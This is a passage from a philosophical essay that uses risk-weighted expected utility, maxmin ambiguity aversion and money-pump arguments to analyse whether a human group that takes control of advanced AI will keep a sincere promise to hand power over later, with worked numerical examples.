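Impatience can make a group reverse its plan even if it learns nothing new and every outcome is certain. Suppose that the group loses 6 units of value on the day it gives up control and gains 10 a year later, and that it counts anything in the future at half its value. In 2030, with the handover still ahead, the group values it at half of (10 − 6), or 2. On the day, the loss counts in full and the gain still counts at half, so the handover is worth 5 − 6, or −1. The group puts it off for a year, and next year does so again. The economist Robert Strotz studied reversals of this kind in the 1950s and concluded that the plan that is best today generally "will not be obeyed", as Sarin and Wakker quote him. Etchart-Vincent sets such cases aside by considering only decisions whose outcome arrives at the end, so that the time between choices doesn't matter.

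Holding power might also change what the group wants. Its members could start out wanting people to govern themselves and, after four years of being obeyed and praised, come to want to rule. Etchart-Vincent discusses a similar case from Hammond, the potential addict, who would most like to drink for a while and then stop. He can choose not to start, but once he starts he won't be able to stop. His best plan fails because drinking changes him, whatever his attitude to risk. The group's values could likewise change while its attitude to risk stays the same as in 2030.

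Finally, the group may have lost control to someone else by 2035. If new leaders who never made the promise refuse to share power, the promise has failed because keeping it was up to other people, and both groups may have been consistent.

Maximising expected utility removes the inconsistency that comes from Allais or Ellsberg preferences, but it does not prevent any of these four. A planner who maximises expected utility could still fail to hand over control.

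### Inconsistency and loss

The usual argument against dynamic inconsistency is that it can lead a person to give up money and get nothing in return. Suppose Ines holds the plan that amounts to C, and someone offers to swap it for D if she pays $1. She prefers D, so she pays. If her ticket is above 11, she gets no prize under either plan and has lost $1. If it is 11 or lower, she now prefers the sure million to the gamble, pays another $1 to switch back, and has lost $2. Either way, she would have done better to keep C. Elga and Gustafsson's argument against ambiguity aversion relies on a similar sequence of trades.

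Ines loses money only if she fails to foresee that she will switch back. If she foresaw it, she would refuse the first trade. The example shows that it is a mistake to act on inconsistent preferences without foresight, but not that the preferences themselves are irrational. However, looking ahead can mean giving up the plan she likes best.

Etchart-Vincent lists other possible drawbacks of inconsistency, including a willingness to refuse free information. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that refusing information can be sensible. Someone who flips a coin to be fair should avoid learning how it landed until she has decided who wins on heads. Calling this irrational assumes that her concern with chances is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They also argue that a preference can reasonably change when the facts that supported it change, as when the odds on red stop being known.

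This is a good defence of the preferences, so inconsistency seems better treated as a warning of possible loss than as irrational in itself. But the defence only addresses whether the chooser is reasonable and loses anything. A group that decides to keep control of AI may lose nothing by its own standards, while everyone who accepted the concentration because they expected a handover is worse off. Those people need to know whether the group will still want to share power when the time comes, and it would not help them if the group had a sensible reason for changing its mind.

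## Risk-weighted expected utility and the handover

A group can sincerely plan to share power and later prefer to keep it, just because of how it weighs risk. A numerical example using Buchak's theory can show this reversal, and how easily changing the numbers removes it or makes it go in the opposite direction.

### The risk function

There is a second way to calculate an option's expected utility, which gives the same total as the usual sum. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome, since the person will do at least that well, and adds each step up from it, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) follows this second method, except that the person first applies a risk function, r, to each probability. If the outcomes x₁ to xₙ run from worst to best and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

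REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The risk function r takes a number p between 0 and 1 and returns another. It must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and never fall as p rises. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) explains r(p) as the weight a person places on the best p-portion of an option's outcomes. Someone with r(p) = p maximises expected utility.

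If r(p) = p², the best half of the possibilities gets a weight of 1/4 and the worst half gets 3/4. This function is convex, meaning its graph gets steeper as p grows. The best outcomes fall on the flat part near 0 and the worst fall on the steep part near 1, so the best 1% of possibilities gets a weight of 0.0001, while the worst 1% gets 0.0199. A person with a convex risk function is therefore risk-averse, and a person with a concave one is risk-seeking.

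Buchak gives the example of a choice between law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in both. Music school has the higher expected utility, 1 to 0.99. With r(p) = p², law school has the higher risk-weighted expected utility, 0.98 to 0.1, and a career in music would have to be worth more than 98 to reverse that. So a person who is risk-averse in Buchak's sense still gives weight to good outcomes, unlike someone who considers only the worst case.

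The same function produces the Allais choices. If one million dollars has utility 1 and five million has utility 2, the sure million (A) is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02. So this person picks A and D, as most people do.

An option's REU can differ from its average payoff. With r(p) = p², a bet that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails has an REU of 25, although it pays 50 on average. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has objected that REU figures make poor estimates. Suppose one person values a bet on heads and a bet on tails at 25 each, and another values them at 50 each. However the coin lands, the first person's squared errors add up to 6,250 and the second person's to 5,000. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that the figure is meant to rank options as means to an end, and that someone who cares more about bad outcomes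 will not count all errors equally. This seems right, but it means that a planner who wants to know how well a plan will turn out on average should look at its expected utility.

### Taking risks for future people

A planner who takes control of AI is gambling mostly with the lives of other people, most of whom have not been born. It isn't obvious that the planner's own attitude to risk should guide the decision.

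Buchak thinks that reasonable people can differ widely in how they balance caution against boldness when choosing for themselves. But when we choose for someone else whose attitude to risk we don't know, she argues, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude a reasonable person could have. For example, a driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to take the risk. Buchak guesses, and calls it very speculative, that caring five times as much about the worst half of the possibilities as about the best half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. With r(p) = p², the ratio is three to one.

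Because nobody knows how future people will feel about risk, Buchak concludes that decision-makers should be very risk-averse when the largest effects of a choice fall on many future people. In her simplified climate example, drastic warming has a utility of −10,000 for future people. Unlimited emissions carry a 5% chance of drastic warming, with a utility of 500 if it doesn't happen. Strict limits carry a 1% chance, with a utility of 0 if it doesn't happen. Unlimited emissions have the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. But with r(p) = p², strict limits have the higher risk-weighted expected utility, −199 against −524.

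The argument relies on the claim that someone who ends up badly off is entitled to complain that we took too much risk, but someone who ends up fairly well off is not entitled to complain that we took too little. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why this asymmetry should hold and defends it as a description of how we treat such complaints.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) finds her rule too strict because it would forbid taking a risk on someone's behalf even if there were only a one in a million chance that they would refuse it. He would give cautious people's preferences extra weight but would not let them decide every case. If three of eight roped climbers would rather turn back than risk a fall that would injure them all, he thinks the leader should turn back.

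Pettigrew then applies risk aversion to human survival. In his model, a very long and happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and an equally long and miserable one 1 in 10 million. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved everyone else. An expected-utility maximiser would donate to prevent extinction, since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But if r(p) is p to the power 1.5, which is less cautious than p², the miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one. The planner should then prefer a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept this or to treat it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. The result is also fragile at that exponent, because preventing extinction would soon become the better choice if the donations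 also made the happy future more likely relative to the miserable one.

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk does not support this way of choosing. Suppose two people both have r(p) = p². Either each gets a welfare of 5, or a coin toss gives one of them 11 and the other 0. The toss is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11, so a planner who applies a risk function to total welfare, as Pettigrew does, will toss the coin. But each person values the toss at only 2.75 and would refuse it. It is hard to see how overruling them both respects their caution.

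According to Mogensen (2024), the published version of the same paper, Pettigrew replied that only the choice of risk function must be justifiable to the people affected, and that the theory of what is good determines the rest. Mogensen doubts that two people who both wanted the other option would accept this as a justification. The alternative is to add up each person's REU. That fails when a choice affects who will exist, because a person who is never born has no welfare level to put into the formula. Mogensen considers a repair that first calculates a value for each possible population and then combines those values, but in his example, adding one more person with a life worth living lowers the value of an option from 6.67 to 4.56, which is absurd.

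Who holds power over AI will affect who is born, so Mogensen's objection also applies to a handover. A planner can still be risk-averse about how humanity fares, based on their own attitude to risk, and Pettigrew's paper also considers such planners. But they can't easily claim to be deferring to future people.

### A handover in numbers

Suppose a planner has r(p) = p² and cares only about how humanity fares. Lasting bad rule has a utility of 0, shared control 50, and a near-best future 100. These figures and the probabilities that follow are illustrative, not estimates.

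The planner takes control of advanced AI. There is a 0.7 chance that control later becomes shared again whatever the planner intended, perhaps because rivals catch up or a legislature steps in. There is a 0.3 chance that the planner still holds power when the handover is due and has to choose whether to give it up. Handing over guarantees shared control. Keeping power gives a 0.8 chance of the near-best future and a 0.2 chance of lasting bad rule, since even a well-meaning ruler may make terrible mistakes.

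| | Chance of bad rule (0) | Chance of shared control (50) | Chance of near-best future (100) | Expected utility | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: plan to hand over | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| At the start: plan to keep power | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 59 | 47.06 |
| At the choice: hand over | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| At the choice: keep power | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 80 | 64 |

At the start, the plan to keep power has a 0.94 chance of bringing at least shared control and a 0.24 chance of bringing the near-best future. Its REU is therefore

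r(0.94) × 50 + r(0.24) × 50 = 44.18 + 2.88 = 47.06.

The plan to hand over is worth 50, so the planner sincerely prefers it. But when the time comes to choose, keeping power is worth r(0.8) × 100 = 64 and handing over is still worth 50, so the planner now prefers to keep power. They have learnt only that control did not revert, which the plan allowed for, and they value the outcomes as before.

The weights explain the reversal. Compared with shared control, keeping power offers a possible gain of 50 and a possible loss of 50, and the gain is four times as likely as the loss at both times. But at the start, the near-best future gets a weight of only 0.0576, while bad rule gets 1 − 0.8836, or 0.1164, so the possible loss counts for more. At the time of the choice, the near-best future gets 0.64 and bad rule gets 0.36, so the possible gain counts for more.

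These weights change because of the 0.7 chance of shared control, which ranks between the other two outcomes. At the start, the near-best future makes up only the top 24% of the possibilities, where the curve is nearly flat, and bad rule makes up the bottom 6%, where it is steepest. Per unit of probability, the loss counts about eight times as much as the gain, so odds of four to one are not good enough. When the planner reaches the choice, shared control is possible only if they hand over. The near-best future now makes up the top 80%, which includes much of the steep part of the curve, and the loss counts only 2.25 times as much as the gain, so odds of four to one are more than enough.

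Someone who maximises expected utility prefers to keep power both at the start, by 59 to 50, and at the choice, by 80 to 50. Their preference does not reverse, but they never intended to share power. With these numbers, the only planner who initially intends to share power is the one who will later want to keep it. If that planner is naive, they keep power. If they are sophisticated, they foresee before taking control that they would keep it. If they are resolute, they hand it over anyway.

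The planner could avoid the reversal by working backwards, but they would no longer be following REU as Buchak defines it, which requires them to use the final outcomes. They would value the later choice at 64, since that is what it will be worth to them, and treat the whole plan as a 0.7 chance of 50 and a 0.3 chance of 64. That gives 50 + r(0.3) × 14, or 51.26, so they would intend to keep power from the start. Like Ruth in the Allais case, they would be giving up reduction, because two plans with the same final probabilities could have different values.

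Buchak accepts that the value of one part of a plan depends on the rest of it, and thinks this is natural for someone who cares about the overall spread of outcomes. The philosopher R. A. Briggs has pointed out that this dependence makes decisions harder, because such a person often can't settle part of a problem separately. Buchak replies that they can when no outcome elsewhere falls between the best and worst outcomes of that part. The handover doesn't meet this condition, because shared control falls between bad rule and the near-best future. A committee that had to advise on the handover in advance would therefore need to know how likely control is to revert, even though its advice would matter only if control had not reverted.

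### Changing the numbers

The reversal happens only if the choice is fairly unlikely to arise. Let q be the chance that it does. The planner intends to keep power from the start if the weight on the near-best future exceeds the weight on bad rule:

(0.8q)² > 1 − (1 − 0.2q)², which simplifies to 0.68q > 0.4.

So the reversal disappears if q is above about 0.59. If nobody else could interrupt the takeover, q would be high, and a planner with these utilities would never intend to hand over. If others have a good chance of taking the power back, the planner can honestly intend to hand over and later change their mind.

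The result also depends on how much the planner trusts themselves to rule well. With q back at 0.3, a planner who puts the chance of a near-best future under their own rule below about 0.71 prefers to hand over at both times. One who puts it above about 0.88 prefers to keep power at both times. A planner between these thresholds prefers to hand over when making the plan, but prefers to keep power when the choice comes.

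The reversal occurs only at intermediate levels of caution. Suppose r(p) is p raised to some power, and the other numbers are those of the main example. The planner intends to keep power throughout if the exponent is below about 1.64, and prefers to hand it over throughout if the exponent is above about 3.1. The reversal occurs between these values, and Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution, an exponent of about 2.6, falls in this range. A planner who took her advice and was as cautious on behalf of future people as that limit allows could therefore still plan to hand over power and later want to keep it.

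The reversal depends on the function's shape as well. For example, r(p) = p/(2 − p) is also convex, but it gives the worst half of the possibilities only twice the weight of the best half. In the main example, a planner with this function would assign the plan to keep power a value of 51.16 and prefer it to handing over from the start, so the reversal would not occur.

Now suppose that if the planner loses control, it goes to someone who imposes lasting bad rule, so that branch gives 0 instead of 50. With r(p) = p² and the original probabilities, the plan to keep power is worth r(0.24) × 100 = 5.76 at the start, and the plan to hand over is worth r(0.3) × 50 = 4.5. The planner intends to keep power and still wants to when the choice comes. Because the square of a product is the product of the squares, both starting values are the later values, 64 and 50, multiplied by r(0.3) = 0.09, so their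 order can't change. The same is true of any power of p. The planner also does not reverse if the other branch gives 100, since keeping power is then worth 88.36 at the start and handing over is worth 74.50.

With r(p) = p/(2 − p), a bad outcome on the other branch can cause the opposite reversal. Let the chance of reaching the choice be 0.5 and the chance that keeping power succeeds be 0.65.

| | Hand over | Keep power |
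|---|---|---|
| At the start | r(0.5) × 50 = 16.67 | r(0.325) × 100 = 19.40 |
| At the choice | 50 | r(0.65) × 100 = 48.15 |

This planner takes control intending to keep it but, when the choice comes, prefers to hand it over. The near-best future is worth twice as much as shared control, so the planner prefers handing over only if shared control gets more than twice the weight. At the start neither outcome is certain, and shared control gets a weight of 0.33 against 0.19 for the near-best future, a ratio of about 1.7. At the choice, handing over guarantees shared control, which therefore gets a weight of 1 against 0.48, a ratio of about 2.1. The planner gives up power because it is attracted to a sure thing, as people are when they take the certain million in the Allais problem.

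A risk-averse planner may come to want to break a promise to share power, or to share power that they had meant to keep. Predicting either change requires knowing what happens if they lose control, how likely that is, and the exact shape of their risk function, as well as that they are risk-averse.

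## Ambiguity aversion and the handover

In the risk-weighted example, the planner knew every probability. A real planner would know far less about how a future elected assembly would govern advanced AI. Someone who dislikes acting on unknown odds can sincerely plan to hand power to such an assembly and later prefer to keep that power, even if they have no special dislike of risk.

### Maxmin expected utility

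Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, values an act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability functions, C:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)],

where f is the act, u(f) is the utility of its outcome, and E_P is the average under the probability function P. The person then chooses the act with the highest value. If C contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility.

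For Ellsberg's urn, suppose C contains every function that gives red a chance of 1/3 and splits the other 2/3 between black and yellow. If the $100 prize has a utility of 100, a bet on red is worth 33.3 and a bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. A bet on black or yellow is worth 66.7, while a bet on red or yellow is worth 33.3, because there may be no yellow balls. So the person makes the usual choices. No single probability function can reproduce these values, because the worst case differs from bet to bet. For black it is an urn with 60 yellow balls, and for red or yellow it is an urn with 60 black ones.

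The set C can leave out some of the possible probability functions. Someone who thinks the urn holds at least 15 black balls would leave out the functions that give black a probability below 1/6. Theorists disagree about whether C describes only what the person believes or also how cautious they are.

Two other models allow the urn choices. Choquet expected utility gives events weights that need not add up, so black and yellow might get 1/6 each while "black or yellow" gets 2/3. In the smooth model, a person assigns probabilities to the probability functions, and a concave function lowers the value of an act whose expected utility varies a lot across those probability functions.

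### Updating and dilation

When a person with a set of probability functions learns something, the simplest procedure is to update each function by Bayes' rule and apply maxmin to the new set. If they learn that event E has happened, they replace each function P with the function that assigns any event A the probability P(A and E)/P(E).

News can move a probability up or down, and when beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one, it can also turn a precise probability into a range. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the chance that an unrelated claim is true could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows both answers says that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. The chance of heads, which was 1/2, could now be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The range is the same if the friend says instead that the coin landed heads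 if and only if the claim is false.

This is called dilation, which strictly means that the range of probabilities widens whatever the person learns. Critics find it strange that someone can hold a precise probability today while being sure that tomorrow's news, whatever it is, will leave them with a wide range. For a planned handover, a weaker effect is enough, in which the range widens after one particular piece of news.

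### A handover to an assembly

A planner leads a founding team that takes control of advanced AI and is to hand that control to an elected assembly. Suppose that exactly one of three things is true: the team is fit to rule, the assembly is fit to rule, or power will disperse by itself before the handover is due. A fit ruler or dispersal has a utility of 100, and an unfit ruler has a utility of 0 (these figures and the probabilities below are again illustrative). The planner has enough evidence about the team to put its chance of being fit at exactly 1/3. The assembly's chance of being fit could be anything from 1/6 to 1/2, and the chance of dispersal is the remainder, which is also between 1/6 and 1/2.

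| | Chance of a good outcome | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: plan to hand over | exactly 2/3 | 66.7 |
| At the start: plan to keep power | 1/2 to 5/6 | 50 |
| After learning that power won't disperse: hand over | 1/3 to 3/5 | 33.3 |
| After learning that power won't disperse: keep power | 2/5 to 2/3 | 40 |

The plan to hand over succeeds unless the team is the fit ruler, so its chance of success is exactly 2/3. The plan to keep power succeeds unless the assembly is the fit ruler. The chance of that could be as high as 1/2, so this plan's chance of success could be as low as 1/2. The planner therefore prefers to hand over.

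Then the planner learns that power will not disperse. If the assembly's chance was 1/2, the team's chance is now (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2), or 2/5, and the assembly's is 3/5. If the assembly's chance was 1/6, the team's chance is now 2/3 and the assembly's is 1/3. At worst, keeping power is worth 40 and handing over is worth 33.3, so the planner prefers to keep power. The planner had allowed for this news when making the plan, and the planner's values have not changed.

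Dispersal protected the original plan against the unknown odds. Any probability the assembly lacked went to dispersal, which was equally good, so the two uncertainties cancelled out. Once dispersal is impossible, the planner has to rely on the assembly alone. The team's chance is now imprecise too, but its worst case is better than the assembly's.

An expected-utility maximiser would not reverse their preference, because they would assign the assembly a single probability. They would prefer to hand over power at both times if that probability was above 1/3, and to keep power at both times if it was below. The maxmin planner's range includes probabilities both above and below 1/3.

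The reversal requires the top of the assembly's range to be above 1/3, and the top multiplied by the bottom to be below 1/9. With the top at 1/2, the reversal disappears once the bottom is above 2/9. For example, a planner who put the assembly's chance between 1/4 and 1/2 would hand over as planned, by 42.9 to 40. Narrowing the range doesn't remove the reversal if the range stays centred on 1/3, although in a narrow range the planner has only a slight preference for keeping power.

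If the assembly's chance were exactly 1/3 and the team's ran from 1/6 to 1/2, the reversal would go the other way. The planner would intend to keep power but prefer to give it up after learning that it won't disperse. People in power usually have more evidence about themselves than about a successor, so the first case is more likely, although they may overrate that evidence.

### Why another way of updating doesn't help

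Changing the planner's procedure of updating every function separately only moves the problem, as a second version of the example shows. Suppose dispersal would be a disaster, with a utility of 0. At the start, keeping power is worth 33.3 and handing over is worth 16.7, so the planner intends to keep power.

Once the planner learns that power will not disperse, the two versions are identical. By separability, the planner must then make the same choice in both, and so will depart from one of the two plans. Someone betting on the urn does the same after learning that the ball isn't yellow. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2008) bases part of its case against the urn choices on this conflict.

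Gilboa and Schmeidler have also studied a rule that keeps only the functions on which the news was most likely. Under this rule, the planner keeps only the function that gives the assembly a chance of 1/2, because dispersal was least likely on that function. The assembly is then worth 60 and the team 40, so the planner carries out the handover in the main example. In the version with disastrous dispersal, however, they intend to keep power and end up giving it away.

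Elga and Gustafsson prove that reversals are unavoidable, and their proof does not rely on any formula for ambiguity aversion. They assume that a person can compare any two acts and ranks acts without cycles, both before and after learning something. The person's preferences between outcomes stay the same, and the person knows all this. After learning something, the person ignores what acts would have yielded in states they have ruled out. The person would also rather bet on a claim with well-understood odds than on one with poorly understood odds, and would rather bet against the first than against the second.

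The first claim is that a fair coin landed heads, and the second is that an untried medical procedure works. The person prefers betting on heads to betting that the procedure works, and prefers betting on tails to betting that it fails. They are about to learn whether the two claims match (both true or both false).

If the claims match, a bet on heads and a bet on the procedure pay the same, so the person is indifferent between them. Suppose that if the claims don't match, the person would like the bet on the procedure at least as much as the bet on heads. Then, although they prefer the bet on heads now, they know they will no longer prefer it once they learn whether the claims match.

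Suppose instead that they would still prefer a bet on heads to a bet on the procedure after learning that the claims do not match. A bet on heads would then pay exactly when the procedure fails, and a bet on the procedure would pay exactly when the coin landed tails. So they would prefer a bet on the procedure's failure to a bet on tails. If they learned that the claims match, they would be indifferent between these two bets. But at the start they preferred the bet on tails to the bet on failure, so they would lose that preference whatever they learned.

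The person must therefore give up one of the two initial preferences, and can see this in advance. The planner's reversal has the same form. The planner prefers the handover now but will not prefer it after learning whether power disperses. If it does, handing over and keeping power are equally good, and if it doesn't, keeping power is better.

### The money pump

Elga and Gustafsson then show how such a reversal leads to a loss. They assume that a person always prefers an act to the same act with a small penalty, and that the penalty can be small enough to leave the person's other preferences unchanged. They also assume that the person chooses rationally at every node they can reach without having made a mistake, and takes those later choices into account when making earlier ones.

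To apply the argument to the handover, suppose the planner has a plan to hand over power that costs 1 unit whatever happens, perhaps to keep the assembly ready. They can pay 1 more unit now to make the handover irrevocable. If they don't, they will learn whether power disperses, and can then either continue with the plan or drop it, which saves the first unit and lets them keep any power they still have.

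The planner will drop the plan whether or not power disperses. If it does, dropping the plan yields 100 rather than 99. If it does not, keeping power is worth 40, while the handover, with its cost, is worth 32.3. Declining the offer therefore means keeping power, which is worth 50 at the start. An irrevocable handover is worth 64.7 after both costs, so the planner pays. They end up 1 unit worse off in every state than if they had declined the offer and carried out their plan.

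A planner who doesn't look ahead loses in the same way as Ines in the Allais example. They value the plan to keep power at 51, including a bonus of 1 unit, and the plan to hand over at 65.7 after its cost, so they choose to hand over and give up the bonus. After either piece of news, they switch back to keeping power, but without the bonus.

The result for planners who look ahead is more surprising. Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought that looking ahead "escapes the paradox of choosing dominated acts", and earlier proofs of such losses needed stronger assumptions. Some relied on the assumption that people expect to choose rationally even at nodes they could reach only by choosing irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson don't need that assumption, because their sophisticated chooser pays at the first node and has no more choices to make.

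Whether the planner wastes the unit depends on what they could have done instead. They could have declined the offer and carried out the handover without paying anything more, but they correctly expected not to. The payment buys them something valuable if they can't change their later preferences, but nothing if they could have kept to the plan, as defenders of resolute choice think they could. Everyone who was counting on the handover benefits from the payment either way.

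Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge several limits. Their condition doesn't capture everything one might call ambiguity sensitivity. The money pump doesn't work on people who use unknown odds only to break ties, since they wouldn't pay even a small amount to avoid them. It also doesn't cover people who can't compare some acts, although Gustafsson has argued elsewhere that they face money pumps of their own. Showing that people are irrational because they can be exploited takes further argument, including showing that people who treat unknown odds like any others can avoid such losses.

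### Rectangular sets

One repair restricts the set of probability functions so that the planner's early and late preferences agree. Epstein and Schneider (2003) showed that a maxmin chooser is dynamically consistent in a given tree if and only if the set is rectangular and the chooser updates every function in it by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if one can take the chances of the possible pieces of news from any function in it, take the chances of everything else given the news from any other, and combine them into a function that is also in the set.

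The planner's set fails this test. One of its functions gives a 5/6 chance that power doesn't disperse, and another gives the team a 2/3 chance if it doesn't. Combining the two gives the team an overall chance of 5/9, but every function in the set gives the team exactly 1/3.

The smallest rectangular set that contains all the original functions combines every chance from 1/2 to 5/6 that power won't disperse with every later chance for the team from 2/5 to 2/3. The plan to hand over now has a worst-case chance of failure of 5/6 × 2/3, which leaves a value of 44.4. The plan to keep power has a worst-case chance of failure of 5/6 × 3/5, which leaves 50. After learning that power won't disperse, the planner still values keeping power at 40 and handing over at 33.3, so they prefer to keep power at both times.

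This makes the planner consistent, but the planner has to give up the handover. It also discards information. The team's chance of being fit was exactly 1/3 and now ranges from 1/5 to 5/9, while the plan to hand over had a known 2/3 chance of success that now ranges from 4/9 to 4/5. A planner with good evidence for the original figures would have to treat them as uncertain just because of the order in which news will arrive.

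Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the news will be about. The planner's original set is rectangular if the only news before the handover is whether the team is fit, since every function gives that the same chance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should give advice about any information people may receive, including information that causes the theory trouble. Learning that power will not disperse is nothing unusual. Epstein and Schneider themselves, quoted by Hill, concluded from the urn example that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic".

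### Updating that depends on the plan

Another solution keeps the planner's initial preferences but changes the rule for updating them. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) apply Bayes' rule to only some of the original priors, selected according to the planner's preferences, the news and the choices that were available. Their rules were the first, for any model of this kind, to reconcile the urn choices with dynamic consistency after any news to which the planner had given some weight.

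In the handover, the planner only needs to discard the functions that gave the assembly a chance below 2/9. After learning that power will not disperse, they then value both options at 40, so they have no reason to depart from the plan. If they discard a few more functions, they prefer the handover. In the version where dispersal would have been a disaster, they carry out the plan to keep power without discarding any.

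*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the approach to the smooth model and others. In one example, an urn has 30 black balls, either 20 or 40 red balls with equal probability, and the rest yellow. A person learns that a ball drawn from the urn is not yellow. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there are only 20 red balls is now 0.42. Under the paper's rule, the person gives this possibility a weight of 0.46 if their chosen bet was on black, but 0.38 if it was on red or yellow.

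Someone choosing in advance how to update would choose such a rule because it gives the best results as they judge them at the start. A planner who wants to hand over would therefore want their later self to discard pessimistic views about the assembly. But the later self has no evidence against those views and would discard them because they would upset the plan.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein make this objection with a sunk cost. In the handover case, suppose dispersal is worth 0 unless the planner spends some money in advance, which makes dispersal worth 100. If the cost is less than 33.3 units, the planner spends the money and plans to hand over. If it is more, they save the money and plan to keep power. Now they learn that power won't disperse. Any money they spent was for something that won't happen, yet a planner who updates to stay consistent hands over only if they spent it. Economists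 teach students to ignore costs they can't recover, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person would be embarrassed to notice that their choice depended on one.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that such rules are meant to depend on the plan, so pointing out that they do does not refute them. He adds that the sunk cost is a distraction, because it only determines which plan looks best at the start. One could set it to zero and compare the two later choices separately.

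His own objection is different. Suppose an urn contains 30 black balls and at most 30 red ones, and a person will bet on red or black if the ball drawn is not yellow. If yellow pays a prize, betting on red is one of the best plans, and to keep to it the person must discard every function except the one that treats the three colours as equally likely, so they see no ambiguity between red and black. If yellow pays nothing, they keep all the functions and do see ambiguity. Yet in both cases they have learned the same thing, that the ball is not yellow. Ellsberg said ambiguity depends on how much information people have and how reliable it is, and a prize they didn't win cannot change either.

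Siniscalchi's objection seems the more serious of the two for a handover. A planner's reasons for trusting an assembly should come from evidence about it. Outsiders could examine that evidence, but they could not easily check whether a holder of power had discarded the right doubts.

### What the planner expects to learn

Rectangular sets are also the form of belief that Hill's theorem requires of a consistent person who expects only one particular report. A consistent planner with the original, non-rectangular set must therefore expect some news other than whether power disperses. An analyst who gives this planner a simpler tree, in which that is the only news, has modelled the wrong problem, so Hill advises the analyst to recheck the tree.

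This is good advice for the handover, because a group that takes power in 2030 cannot know exactly what it will have learnt by 2035. It may find out whether power will disperse, receive an audit of the assembly, or hear nothing conclusive. However, Hill does not set out to defend dynamic consistency itself. If a planner has solid evidence that the team's chance is 1/3 and knows exactly what news is coming, Hill's result means they must either give up the precise 1/3 or be inconsistent.

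Consistency in Hill's sense also doesn't guarantee a handover. The drug company investor's first preference only has to match one of her later ones. Similarly, a planner could consistently prefer the handover overall while expecting to keep power after one particular finding. An honest planner would have to announce that finding in advance, because the people who accept the concentration of power would otherwise think the promise was unconditional.

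### Refusing free information

Suppose the planner can either decide irrevocably today or wait to hear whether power will disperse, and the delay itself does no harm. Deciding today to hand over is worth 66.7, while waiting is worth 50, because they expect to keep power if they wait. So they decide today, and would give up as much as 16.7 units to avoid waiting for the news.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this is absurd. People usually justify ambiguity aversion by a lack of reliable information, so you would expect ambiguity-averse people to welcome more of it, but the planner pays to remain ignorant. They borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person wouldn't regret it after seeing it analyzed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that the urn choices pass this test once people see where those choices lead.

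Siniscalchi accepts the test but thinks they misread the refusal. Waiting provides information, but it also leaves the decision to preferences the planner doesn't share yet, while deciding today lets the planner act on their present ones. The planner may therefore value information but value commitment more. Similarly, someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2 doesn't necessarily like risk, since the gamble also has a higher average payoff.

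A test of whether the planner dislikes information itself has to compare the same commitment with and without the information. An irrevocable handover is worth 66.7 whether or not the news arrives first, so the planner doesn't mind hearing it. More generally, information can't make a person worse off if they can commit to any plan, because they can always commit to ignoring it. In an example from Siniscalchi, information would double the value of the best available plan if the person could commit, but a person who can't commit gains nothing from it.

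Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the appeal to commitment. They agree that it can make sense to tie one's hands against an opponent, or to throw away cigarettes before a craving comes. But they argue that a craving is a physical fact, whereas a set of probability functions is a model that the person built to help them think, and can change if it leads them to pay to remain ignorant. Siniscalchi answers that one should study people's preferences only after giving them as much time as they want to reconsider. If their preferences are still inconsistent, pointing this out is not a criticism of how they cope with it. He also sees no objective way to separate legitimate urges from illegitimate ones.

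Siniscalchi seems right about what the refusal shows, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right that a planner should ask whether to reconsider the model. If the planner does so and settles on a single probability for the assembly, the inconsistency disappears, but the effect on the handover depends on that probability. If it is above 1/3, the handover becomes reliable, which people waiting for their share of power would welcome. If it is below 1/3, the planner will never intend to hand over power.

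Hill questions whether the information is free. Accepting an offer of information changes what a person expects to learn, and so can change their beliefs before any news arrives. Suppose the investor expects to hear whether the drug's performance was regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it was bad. She should accept if she would receive both reports, but she may reasonably refuse if the second would replace the first, because she would lose information she was counting on. Hill proves that a maxmin chooser who satisfies this version of dynamic consistency turns down information only when it would replace other information they expected to receive.

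A planner could apply this by asking whether waiting for news about dispersal would mean giving up anything else, such as a review of the team's own fitness. If waiting would mean giving up nothing else, refusing to wait suggests that the planner is not consistent even in Hill's sense, and that the plan depends on never reaching the later choice.

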